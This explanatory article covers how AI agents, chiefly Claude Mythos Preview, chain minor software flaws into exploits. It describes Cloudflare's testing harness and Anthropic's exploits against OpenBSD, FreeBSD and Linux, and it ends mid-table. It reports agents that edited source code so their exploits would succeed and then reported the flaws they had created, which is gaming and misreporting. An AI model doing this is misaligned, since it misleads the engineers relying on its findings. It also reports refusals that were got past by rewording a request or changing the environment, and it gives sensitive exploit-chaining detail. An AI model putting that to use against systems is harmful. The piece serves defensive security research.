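# How AI agents combine minor software flaws into working exploits

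## Flaws, severity scores and exploit chains

An exploit chain is an attack on software in which one step supplies something that the next step needs. Attackers rely on chains because a single flaw is seldom enough to compromise well-defended software. Until recently, building a chain took a specialist, but in 2026 AI agents began to build them too. An agent is a language model (a program that generates text, including code) connected to tools that let it act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried that the model could turn individual flaws into limited abilities and then combine those abilities into complete attacks.

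Most organisations know of more flaws in their systems than they can fix. They fix the ones with the highest severity scores first and leave the rest for later, assuming that a minor flaw can do only minor harm. That assumption fails when an attacker can combine several minor flaws to do serious harm.

### The parts of a chain

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Publicly known flaws normally have a CVE number, an identifier from a shared public list. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that has a patch, but many systems have not installed it.

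An invented example shows how flaws combine. The staff of a small hotel have three bad habits. The kitchen staff leave the breakfast list, with surnames and room numbers, on a table in a café open to the street. The night clerk gives a replacement key card to anyone who states a surname and the matching room number. The cleaners keep a master key in an unlocked cupboard upstairs, on a corridor that only card holders can enter.

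A manager who considered these habits one at a time could reasonably put off fixing all of them. The list reveals who ordered breakfast. The clerk's habit helps only someone who already knows a guest's name and room, and the cupboard helps only someone who is already upstairs. But a thief who reads the list, asks the clerk for the card and walks to the cupboard can open every room in the building.

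Each habit is a flaw. A primitive is the limited, repeatable ability that a flaw gives an attacker, which here means reading guests' names and room numbers, or obtaining a card. A precondition is something the attacker must have before using a flaw, such as the name and room number that the clerk asks for. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses one or more flaws to reach a harmful goal. The thief's exploit is a chain because each step supplies a precondition of the next. The thief also takes the lift, which carries any card holder to any floor. The lift is a functional gadget, a feature working as intended that an attacker reuses as a step.

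Fixing any one of the habits would stop this thief, but it might not stop another who overhears a guest's name at the bar. It is hard to say which habit is the serious one.

Security specialists also use the word "chain" for something smaller. The *CWE Glossary*, part of a catalogue of common software mistakes maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, defines a chain as a sequence of weaknesses in which one directly creates the conditions for another. In its example, a program calculates how much memory to reserve, but the result is too large for the space that holds the number, so it wraps round to a much smaller one. The program then writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. Such a sequence can occur within a single flaw that has one CVE number. The exploit chains in the cases that follow are wider and often cross from one part of a system to another.

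### Memory errors and logic errors

Two kinds of flaw recur in these cases. Memory errors come mostly from programs in C and C++, which leave the programmer to keep track of what each stretch of memory holds. In an out-of-bounds read, the program reads past the end of the memory it should be using and may reveal the data there. In an out-of-bounds write, it overwrites that data. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare of its own tests, points out that memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent both errors.

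In a use after free, part of a program gives back memory it no longer needs but keeps a pointer, which records the memory's address. Another part then receives the same memory and stores its own data there. When the first part follows its old pointer, it reads or changes data that now belongs to something else. According to MITRE's *CWE-416*, the consequences range from a crash to leaked or corrupted data to an attacker running their own code. MITRE also notes that a use after free always implies an earlier error, such as confusion over which part of the program was responsible for giving the memory back.

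Memory errors are hard to rate because the same kind of mistake can be a nuisance in one program and give an attacker full control of another. The outcome depends on what occupies the memory and how much of it the attacker can influence.

Logic errors leave memory intact. The program runs as written, but the code is wrong. Injection is a common form in web applications. In SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases, a site inserts a visitor's text into a database command without properly checking it for characters with a special meaning. The database then treats part of the text as instructions.

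Missing checks are simpler flaws. MITRE distinguishes authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorization, which establishes what that person may do. An online shop that makes customers log in but shows any invoice to any customer who enters the invoice number is missing an authorization check.

Both families rank high in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), where SQL injection is second, missing authorization fourth, out-of-bounds writes fifth, use after free seventh and out-of-bounds reads eighth. The order is different for flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2025) ranks operating system command injection first, followed by use after free, out-of-bounds writes and missing authentication.

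### Why one flaw is seldom enough

Designers of modern systems assume that some flaws will get through, and they try to limit what an attacker gains from each. A sandbox is a barrier around software that handles untrusted material. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, has one. As Cheng and colleagues explain, it isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects, so that a flaw in V8 does not give an attacker access to the rest of the browser. An attacker who can read and write all the memory inside the sandbox still needs another flaw to escape it.

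With address randomisation, the operating system places a program's parts at unpredictable positions in memory each time the program starts. An attacker who can overwrite any location may still not know which one to overwrite, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. An out-of-bounds read can reveal the address the attacker needs. MITRE lists this among the consequences of such reads, noting that leaked addresses can help an attacker exploit a separate weakness. The kernel, the core of the operating system, has its own version of address randomisation.

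Privilege separation gives the users and programs on a system different rights. An ordinary user can change only their own files, for example, while an administrator can change everyone's. A web server usually runs under an account that can do little beyond serving pages. An attacker who runs their own code on such a server over a network, which is called remote code execution, may therefore start with very limited rights. Gaining greater rights, often full control, is called privilege escalation and generally requires another flaw.

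Many systems also block code from running in memory meant only for data, which stops an attacker from sending in a program and starting it. Return-oriented programming avoids this restriction by using short fragments of the target program's own code, called gadgets. The attacker overwrites the addresses that determine where the processor continues, so that it runs the fragments in the order the attacker needs.

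Each defence makes attacks harder by adding a precondition, but it also gives attackers a use for flaws that would otherwise be almost worthless, such as one that leaks a single memory address.

### How a flaw gets its score

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports security response teams, owns the system. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sets out what an analyst must decide for the base score, which software makers and public databases normally publish.

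Some of these decisions concern how hard the flaw is to use. The analyst records whether an attacker can reach it over a network, only from an account on the machine, or only by touching the device. The analyst also considers whether the attacker must defeat a protection such as address randomisation, and whether success depends on circumstances the attacker cannot fully control, such as the exact timing of two operations. Two further decisions cover what rights the attacker must already hold and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. The remaining decisions concern damage. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data remain trustworthy) and availability as none, low or high, first for the vulnerable system and then for any other affected systems.

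FIRST turned these answers into numbers by way of expert judgment. It sorted some 15 million possible combinations, including optional answers about threats and local conditions, into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts compared the sets with one another, and FIRST ranked them with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rank players. Each set has a score S, which belongs to the most severe combination in it. A flaw lower down in the set scores somewhat less:

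score = S − average of (gᵢ × dᵢ / Dᵢ)

The average runs over groups of related answers. For each group i, gᵢ is the drop in score to the next set below, dᵢ is the number of steps between the flaw and the set's most severe combination, and Dᵢ is the largest number of steps possible within the set. The inputs describe only the flaw under assessment, not the other flaws on the same system.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Organisations can refine the score with information about their own systems and about current attacks. Information about attacks can only lower the score, because the calculation assumes by default that attackers are already using the flaw. An organisation that finds no reported attacks and no public exploit code may therefore reduce the score.

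### What a single score leaves out

FIRST tells analysts to count only the outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. In an example from its guide, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends a certain request. The analyst should record only a serious loss of confidentiality, since nobody knows whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. If the same password leaks to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, the analyst should also record a serious loss of integrity and availability, because that person can log in as the administrator.

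This rule is sensible because, without it, analysts could give almost any leak a very high score by imagining what might come next. A flaw that lets an attacker steal an administrator's password scores in the high band with or without the rule.

The rule has more effect on small leaks. By FIRST's definitions, a flaw that reveals one memory address causes a limited loss of confidentiality and no other damage, which lowers its score. An out-of-bounds write in the same program also scores lower if an attacker can use it only after getting past address randomisation, because the analyst must then rate its complexity as high. Yet the first flaw gives the attacker exactly what they need to get past the randomisation and use the second.

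FIRST does let analysts publish a combined score for a chain, but somebody has to have found the chain first.

### How low-rated flaws pile up

Severity scores are grouped into named bands, which often determine how soon a flaw must be fixed. The bands below come from FIRST. The deadlines come from one practitioner, Pautov, in *CVSS v4.0 The Practical Field Guide*, but organisations set their own.

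| Rating | CVSS score | Time to repair, per Pautov |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | 24–72 hours |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | 30 days |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | 90 days |
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | Next cycle |

A flaw left for the "next cycle" can wait a long time. New flaws keep arriving and teams fix the urgent ones first, so a team with limited hours may never reach the least urgent. An organisation's backlog is the list of known flaws it has not yet fixed. Cloudflare says low-severity bugs have traditionally sat "invisible" in the backlog.

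The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, reported that submissions of new CVEs rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 it added details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to nearly 42,000 CVEs, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind, leaving a backlog of records awaiting analysis. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to flaws that meet certain criteria and labelled the others "lowest priority", though it acknowledges that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Companies that rely on the database therefore have less information for ranking their own unfixed flaws.

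### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, divides the work and checks the results. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.

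*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI agents on writing exploits. Each agent has six tools, which fetch the task, run commands, list files, read files, write files, and submit an attempt for automatic grading. It gets up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one tool use. The agent can take apart, rebuild and run the target program as often as it likes, but the grader uses an untouched copy, so tampering with the program doesn't help.

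Running test code helps an agent find flaws because each attempt gives it feedback. Cloudflare describes Mythos Preview writing code to trigger a suspected flaw, then compiling it and running it in a scratch area. If the attempt fails, the model reads the error, revises its guess and tries again. An agent can build a chain in the same way, testing each primitive separately before joining it to the next. Another section covers ChainAgent, which treats joining primitives as a formal search.

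### Crash, proof of concept, exploit

Reports about AI and hacking are often unclear about how much the AI did. A crash means that the target program stopped. It can be a problem for anyone who depends on the program, and it shows that something went wrong in memory, but it does not show that an attacker can control the error.

A proof of concept is a program or input that demonstrates a flaw. Cheng and colleagues use the term narrowly, for evidence that a bug is reproducible or reachable. They stress that such evidence does not establish that an attacker could use the bug to do harm. Cloudflare uses the term for a working combination of several flaws. Both uses are common, so a reader can't tell from the term alone which is meant.

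A full exploit reaches the harmful goal, which takes more than proving that a flaw exists. In the hotel example, a photograph of the breakfast list would prove that the first flaw exists, but it would not get the thief past the café. Lee and Brumley divide the path from a crash to an exploit into a series of steps: the agent reaches the faulty code, triggers the flaw, builds primitives inside the sandbox, gains access to memory outside it, and finally takes control of the program. An exploit that takes control only when the sandbox is switched off has skipped one of the hardest steps.

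## Cloudflare's test of Claude Mythos Preview on its own code

Cloudflare's network sits in front of millions of websites and applications, so a flaw in its code can affect many people. In spring 2026 the company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. It published the results on 18 May. The account contains few numbers and mostly describes how the model worked and what engineers had to build around it.

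### Project Glasswing

Cloudflare got access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to let organisations that maintain important software search it for flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. At launch, Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. More than 40 other organisations received access. Cloudflare was not one of the eleven and joined by invitation.

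In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. In October, Anthropic began moving project members into the Specialized Access tier of its programme for vetted security professionals. That tier has the fewest safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

The version Cloudflare tested lacked the additional safeguards of generally available models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The test therefore shows what the model could do with few restrictions, not what an ordinary customer could have got from it. Cloudflare also gave the model its source code, whereas an outside attacker would have only the public parts. Cloudflare did the work in a controlled environment and reports that it fixed the flaws that needed fixing.

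### Combining primitives and proving them

Mythos Preview stood out to Cloudflare because it could combine several primitives into a working exploit and could write and run code to prove that a suspected flaw was exploitable.

To explain the first ability, Cloudflare describes a typical attack on a program with a use-after-free bug. The attacker uses the stale pointer to gain read and write access to any address in memory. They use that access to redirect the program's execution, and then take control of the system through return-oriented programming. Cloudflare presents this sequence as an example, not as a chain that the model found.

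Cloudflare ran other leading models in the same harness, and they found "a fair number" of the same flaws. Some also reasoned about the flaws better than the engineers had expected. But the models tended to stop after describing an interesting flaw and why it mattered, without finishing the chain or determining whether the flaw was exploitable.

This comparison is informal. Cloudflare does not name the other models or count how often each one stopped short. It had also reworked its harness to suit Mythos Preview's strengths, with that model's help. If the other models ran in the reworked version, they may have been at a disadvantage.

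In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and he criticises Anthropic for withholding details. His objection is compatible with most of what Cloudflare reports, since Cloudflare saw the largest difference between the models after the flaws had been found. Anthropic also tested this later stage by giving the models known Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

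### The proof loop

An agent proves that a flaw exists by making a prediction and testing it. For example, suppose a hypothetical program reads messages from a network, and each message begins with a number giving its length. The agent suspects that the program uses this number without checking it. If so, a short message that begins with a large number should make the program read past the end of the message.

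The agent writes a small test that passes such a message to the program. It compiles the test (translates it into a form the computer can run) and runs it in a scratch area. If the program reads out of bounds as predicted, this proves that the flaw is real.

The agent can use the output of a failed attempt to judge whether to revise its hypothesis or its test. If the code does not compile, the agent learns something about its tools but nothing about the flaw. If the program runs normally, an earlier check may have rejected the message before it reached the suspect code. A crash in an unexpected place may point to a different mistake.

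Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), a longer account that followed in June, gives a real example. An agent compiled a thirty-line loop that parses messages and ran it with memory protection switched on. The test showed that the program took the size of its reading steps from the stack, where functions keep temporary data, instead of from the message. Anyone on the team could rerun it.

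Cloudflare's agents relied heavily on reading the code and running it. The engineers had connected Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it, but the agents that hunt for flaws did not use it once in a month of runs.

### What repetition can and cannot do

Persistence makes the loop powerful. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

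1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A method that usually fails can still be worth automating. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at 14 attempts and reaches about 92% at 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The 5% rate is an illustration, not a measurement of Mythos Preview.

Real attempts are not independent, because the same agent makes all of them with the same understanding of the code. Suppose that in half of all cases the agent has misread the program so badly that it can never succeed, and in the other half each attempt has a 10% chance. The average chance on the first attempt is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is only about 50%, and a thousand attempts would hardly raise it.

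Dependence between attempts can also help, because an agent that learns from an error message has a better chance on its next attempt. A loop with good feedback can therefore succeed more often than the formula predicts, provided the failures carry useful information and the agent can act on it.

A single run of Cloudflare's early audit instructions found only about half the flaws that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones, so repetition helped. But a model tends to examine the same code in the same way each time, so Cloudflare switches between models, each of which finds a different share of the flaws.

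The model also lost track of flaws it had found earlier, because its context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once) filled up about an hour into a run. The engineers moved the record of findings into a database and kept each agent's task small enough to use less than a quarter of the window.

Sometimes the agent lacked a tool it needed. For example, an agent cannot confirm a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system without a FreeBSD machine to test it on. Cloudflare gave its agents a wishlist for requesting missing tools, and they wrote to it 25,472 times across 128 repositories. When a person supplied the missing item, the system ran the task again.

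In the most awkward failures, agents appeared to have succeeded. Some edited the source code so that their exploit would work, then reported the flaw they had created. Others wrote tests that proved something trivial, such as that a function for executing commands executes commands. Cloudflare now runs every proof against an unmodified copy of the code, much as the grader in ExploitBench does. Before filing a finding, an agent must also state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw lets them cross.

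### Why one coding agent covers so little

Cloudflare had started in 2025 by asking an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. The agent produced findings but left most of the code unexamined. Cloudflare roughly estimates that one session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might try.

One reason is the small context window. As it fills, the software around the model compresses earlier material, and findings can be lost. The other reason is that coding agents pursue one idea at a time, which suits a single stream of work such as adding a feature. A security researcher thoroughly investigates one narrow question, such as whether a visitor's text can end up inside a system command, and then moves on to the next. Covering a large codebase means doing that several thousand times.

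A single agent is still useful when a researcher already has a lead to follow, but Cloudflare needed many agents working in parallel on narrow questions to cover its code.

### The eight stages of the harness

| Stage | What it does | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Maps the code, its entry points and trust boundaries, and draws up the first tasks | Agents wandering without shared background |
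| Hunt | Runs about fifty hunters at once, each looking for one class of attack in one area | The thin coverage of a single agent |
| Validate | Has a separate agent try to disprove each finding | Hunters approving their own mistakes |
| Gapfill | Sends thinly covered areas back for another pass | Drift towards attacks that have already worked |
| Dedupe | Merges findings that share a cause | One mistake appearing many times in the queue |
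| Trace | Checks whether an attacker's input can reach a flaw from outside | Real flaws that an attacker cannot reach |
| Feedback | Creates new hunting tasks in the programs a reachable flaw exposes | Consequences missed in other repositories |
| Report | Writes each finding in a fixed format and submits it | Free-form text that teams cannot search or sort |

Each hunter gets a specific assignment, such as looking for command injection in a particular function, along with notes on the surrounding design. Cloudflare found that this worked better than a general request to look for vulnerabilities. A hunter can also use a few helpers to explore the code. By June the harness had about ten built-in attack classes, and the recon agent could create others for a particular repository.

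The validator has a different prompt from the hunter's. It can only try to disprove the hunter's findings and cannot file its own. In the later version that Cloudflare describes, ordinary code first checks that the files a hunter cites exist and that its test and proposed patch are well formed. The validator then looks for a mistake in the hunter's argument. Findings that survive go to another system, where a different model judges them again.

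Cloudflare considers the tracer the most important stage. Many of its programs share libraries of reusable code, and a flaw in a library is dangerous only where an attacker can get input to it. The tracer checks each program that uses the library for a path from outside input to the flaw. The hunters do not have to do this, because the model reasons better when one agent looks for flaws and another checks whether anyone can reach them.

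Tracing flaws one at a time can miss chains. In the hotel from the previous section, the thief can't reach the unlocked cupboard without a key card, so a tracer that considered only the cupboard might dismiss it. Cloudflare has its hunters over-report small primitives that could form part of a larger attack, but its later checks set some latent risks aside as noise. None of the eight stages is dedicated to combining findings, and Cloudflare does not explain when Mythos Preview built its chains.

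People still chose the repositories, built the harness, supplied missing tools and reviewed proposed fixes. Within a task, the agent formed and tested its hypotheses without help.

### False positives

A model asked to find flaws will report some whether or not the code contains any. In Cloudflare's tests, doubtful reports, hedged with words like "possibly" and "potentially", far outnumbered the solid ones, and someone has to spend time dismissing each of them. Projects in memory-unsafe languages such as C and C++ produced more false positives (reported flaws that turn out not to be real) than other projects.

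Mythos Preview reduced this problem. Its reports had fewer hedges and clearer steps for reproducing a flaw, often with a proof of concept attached. An engineer with a working proof can start on the fix instead of wondering whether the flaw is real.

By June, Cloudflare's first validator was rejecting 11% of findings, down from 40%. The company credits better background information from the recon stage. A validator that had become too lenient would also reject fewer findings, so the rate alone doesn't establish the cause. Cloudflare also doesn't claim to know how many flaws the harness misses, since nobody has a complete list of them. Repeated runs were still finding new ones.

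### Inconsistent refusals

The model sometimes refused to help, even though it came without the usual extra safeguards. In one case it declined to do security research on a project, then agreed after Cloudflare changed something unrelated in the project's environment and left the code the same. In another it found and confirmed several serious memory errors but would not write an exploit to demonstrate them. Its answer changed when Cloudflare reworded the request. Even an identical request could succeed on one run and fail on the next, because the model's output is partly random.

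When a defender gets a finding without a proof, the reason may therefore be that the model refused to write one, not that the flaw is harmless. Attackers may be able to get past refusals just by rephrasing or repeating a request. Cloudflare concludes that generally available models with these abilities need additional safeguards.

### The claim about low-severity bugs

Cloudflare says Mythos Preview can chain low-severity bugs into a single, more severe exploit, but it did not publish enough evidence for readers to check this. It does not say how many chains there were, give severity ratings for the flaws in them, or say whether any chain gave full control of a system. It also does not describe any completed chain from its own code.

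Four days later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The other bugs, about 1,600, had lower ratings, so the model had plenty of minor flaws to work with. It is unknown how many of them it used in chains.

Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that Claude models had found in open-source software. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Cloudflare does not say who rated its bugs as low severity or how.

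### Later figures from Cloudflare and other partners

Cloudflare reported in June that the harness had covered 128 repositories and produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare removed 5,442 of these as duplicates and set aside 1,154 as low-risk or filed against the wrong repository. It sent the remaining 7,245 to its engineering teams.

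Cloudflare runs the harness with whichever model suits it best at the time, so these figures are not a score for Mythos Preview. They also do not include a count of chains. In September, Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues described a version for customers in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, and Cloudflare staff check the results.

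Other partners have reported large numbers of individual flaws. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. After a month, the partners together had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. By October, Anthropic put the partners' total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws, The Hacker News reported. Anthropic said more than 33,000 verified flaws had so far been rated high or critical, which it considers an undercount because only some partners answered its survey.

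Outsiders can check very little of this. Companies often fix flaws in their own products without announcing them, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that such fixes do not appear in Anthropic's public records. Those records cover a separate effort in which Anthropic uses Claude models to search open-source software for flaws.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That rate may not hold for minor flaws, because Anthropic gives priority to severe ones. The confirmed flaws also include some that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, and it knew of 629.

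Maintainers can be harder to convince than security firms. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service by early November. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The service leaves maintainers to do much of the checking that Cloudflare's validators and tracers do before a report reaches an engineer.

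## Anthropic's exploits against OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux

Cloudflare did not describe any chain that Mythos Preview completed, but Anthropic had already published some examples on 7 April 2026, the day it launched Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe several weeks in which a small team used the model to find flaws and write exploits for them. The examples they could discuss come mostly from OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux. Anthropic released more details over the summer, after the maintainers had patched the flaws.

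### The set-up

Anthropic's harness was much simpler than Cloudflare's. The team put the target program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet access. Inside it they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prompt of about a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw in the program. The agent read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws, and then either produced a bug report with a proof of concept or reported that it had found nothing.

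Many copies of the same agent would tend to find the same flaw, so the team gave each one a different file. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A list of constants would get a 1, and code that handles raw data from the internet might get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files.

A final agent checked each report to decide whether the flaw was real and interesting. It filtered out real flaws that would affect very few people in obscure situations. This filtering spares human reviewers a lot of work, but it may discard minor flaws that would be useful in an exploit chain.

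The team focused on memory errors, partly because they are easy to confirm. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses while a program runs, let the team separate real errors from the model's false reports.

### Two errors in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls and routers run it. Mythos Preview found a way to crash it remotely by combining two errors in its code for TCP, the protocol most internet connections use to deliver data reliably.

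In TCP, the receiver acknowledges the bytes that have arrived, so the sender knows what to resend. An extension that OpenBSD adopted in 1998 lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, such as bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of the holes between them.

When OpenBSD received an acknowledgement for a stretch of bytes, it checked that the end of the stretch was within the range it expected but did not check the start. This was normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

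The second error was in the code that updates the list. If a single acknowledgement removed the only hole and also required a new one at the end, the kernel tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, and crashed. Triggering the crash looked impossible, because the acknowledged stretch would have to start at or before the hole and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the hole.

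The missing check made it possible because TCP's byte numbers wrap round to zero after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two numbers came first, OpenBSD in effect took the shorter way round, as on a dial. Suppose the dial has only sixteen numbers, from 0 to 15, the hole starts at 1, and the highest acknowledged byte is 3. An attacker sends an acknowledgement that starts at 10. The shorter way from 1 to 10 is seven steps backwards, so the kernel places 10 before the hole. But the shorter way from 3 to 10 is seven steps forwards, so it also places 10 after the highest acknowledged byte.

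Real acknowledgements never start that far away, so the comparison had worked for 27 years. But an attacker could send one that started about halfway around the range of TCP sequence numbers and crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP, as often as they liked.

Both errors are in the same small piece of code, so this is a chain in MITRE's narrower sense. OpenBSD (2026) fixed the flaw on 25 March with a notice that invalid packets "could crash the kernel". In *OpenBSD 7.9*, heise online points out that the developers labelled the three-line patch a reliability fix, and asks whether the bug was as dramatic as Anthropic had made it seem. Nobody showed that the flaw could do more than crash a machine, though repeatedly crashing a firewall can take a whole company offline. Carlini and colleagues considered it the most critical flaw they found in OpenBSD.

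### What the crash cost to find

The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is misleading because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. They ran the harness on OpenBSD a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000. Anyone looking for this particular flaw would have had to be prepared to pay for a search on that scale, and might still have missed it.

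The larger figure overstates the price for another reason. The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding.

### FreeBSD and the missing canary

FreeBSD is another free operating system, used mostly on servers. The flaw the agent exploited there, CVE-2026-4747, was 17 years old and affected the part of the kernel that shares files over a network using NFS. This time the team also asked the agent to write exploits, to help identify the most serious flaws. After going through hundreds of files over several hours, the agent produced an exploit that gave an attacker root access, or full control of the machine, with no human help after the initial request. An outside company had got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

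The server copied up to 400 bytes of each incoming message into a space on the stack with only 96 bytes left. An attacker could therefore overwrite the next 304 bytes of the stack, including the address that determines where the processor continues.

Compilers commonly protect against such overflows with a stack canary, a value placed between a function's temporary data and its return address. If the value has changed by the time the function ends, the system stops before the attacker gains control. A reviewer might well have dismissed the flaw as just a crash for this reason, and Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged it unexploitable too.

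The attempt to exploit the flaw showed that the function had no canary. FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions that declare a character array, and this one declared an integer array. FreeBSD also did not randomise the kernel's position in memory, so the attacker did not need a leaked address.

The last precondition was the identifier of a known client, because the server rejected messages without one. An attacker could register as a client without logging in, but needed the server's host number and start time to work out the identifier. Guessing these could have meant trying more than four billion combinations. Mythos Preview found that a server offering version 4 of NFS gives anyone who asks the machine's identity and the approximate time the service started, which left only a few guesses. The service is a functional gadget because it was working as designed.

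The model used return-oriented programming to add the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in as root. The sequence was too long for one message, so the model split it across six.

The FreeBSD exploit combined one gadget with one flaw, which was serious rather than minor. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* lists a rating of "high" from both Claude and the maintainers, and Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-4747* gives a CVSS score of 8.8.

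Even that score may be too low. FreeBSD says that an attacker can trigger the overflow without logging in, but that running code in the kernel takes "an authenticated user". The developer markj (2026) writes in *rpcsec_gss*, the note that accompanies the fix, that an unauthenticated user could run code there too, which agrees with Anthropic. Under version 3 of CVSS, an easily exploited network flaw that gives full control scores 8.8 if the attacker needs an ordinary account and 9.8 if they do not. FreeBSD also says that the server must have the kgssapi module loaded, which Carlini and colleagues do not mention.

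### A weak flaw that reveals an address

A clearer example of chaining also comes from FreeBSD. Anthropic published it on 2 June, after the developers had released a patch in April. *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* describes how an attacker could go from "nobody", an account with almost no rights, to root on a standard installation of FreeBSD 14.4.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-5398, is a use-after-free in the terminal code. An attacker can use it to make the kernel run code of their choice, but must first place forged data in memory and know the address where the kernel will find it.

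The second flaw, CVE-2026-6386, makes the kernel treat a gigabyte of the user's own data as the tables it uses to manage memory. The attacker can then make the kernel change four bits in certain values elsewhere in memory. Nicholas Carlini, who reported both flaws, called this ability "awkward to exploit directly". But by watching for these changes in their own gigabyte, an attacker can learn its address. This gives them what the terminal flaw requires, a large area of memory that they control at a known address.

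The published ratings for the separate flaws were low to medium. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-6386* (2026) lists a medium CVSS score of 6.2 for the memory flaw. That score counts only a loss of confidentiality, although the same entry explains that a user can overwrite memory. Cybersecurity Help's *Two privilege escalation vulnerabilities in FreeBSD* (2026) rates both flaws low, whereas Claude and the maintainers rated the pair high.

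Chaining accounts for only part of this difference. Carlini also sent FreeBSD a second exploit that needs just the terminal flaw. This exploit gets the addresses it needs from information that FreeBSD gives every user about their own processes, but it works only with a non-default setting. So a "low" rating for the terminal flaw was hard to defend even without the other flaw. The chained exploit works with default settings but needs a fairly recent processor, at least two CPUs and about 4 GB of free memory.

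Carlini had used a model to find the flaws. He confirmed them on a fresh machine and wrote the report himself, but he warned FreeBSD that he had spent less time checking the model's explanation of the exploits.

### Why a read flaw and a write flaw need each other

Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that allow out-of-bounds writes, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. Even after several thousand scans, Mythos Preview could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. It succeeded only with local privilege escalation, in which an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the machine gains higher privileges.

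The kernel keeps a record of each process's rights. To change that record, an attacker needs a write flaw, and also a read flaw to find it, because address randomisation makes its location unpredictable.

Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen working chains of this kind, each combining two, three or sometimes four flaws. One that Anthropic has since released uses three. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CM0TCREP · torvalds/linux* became public on 17 August, four months after the patch.

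| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
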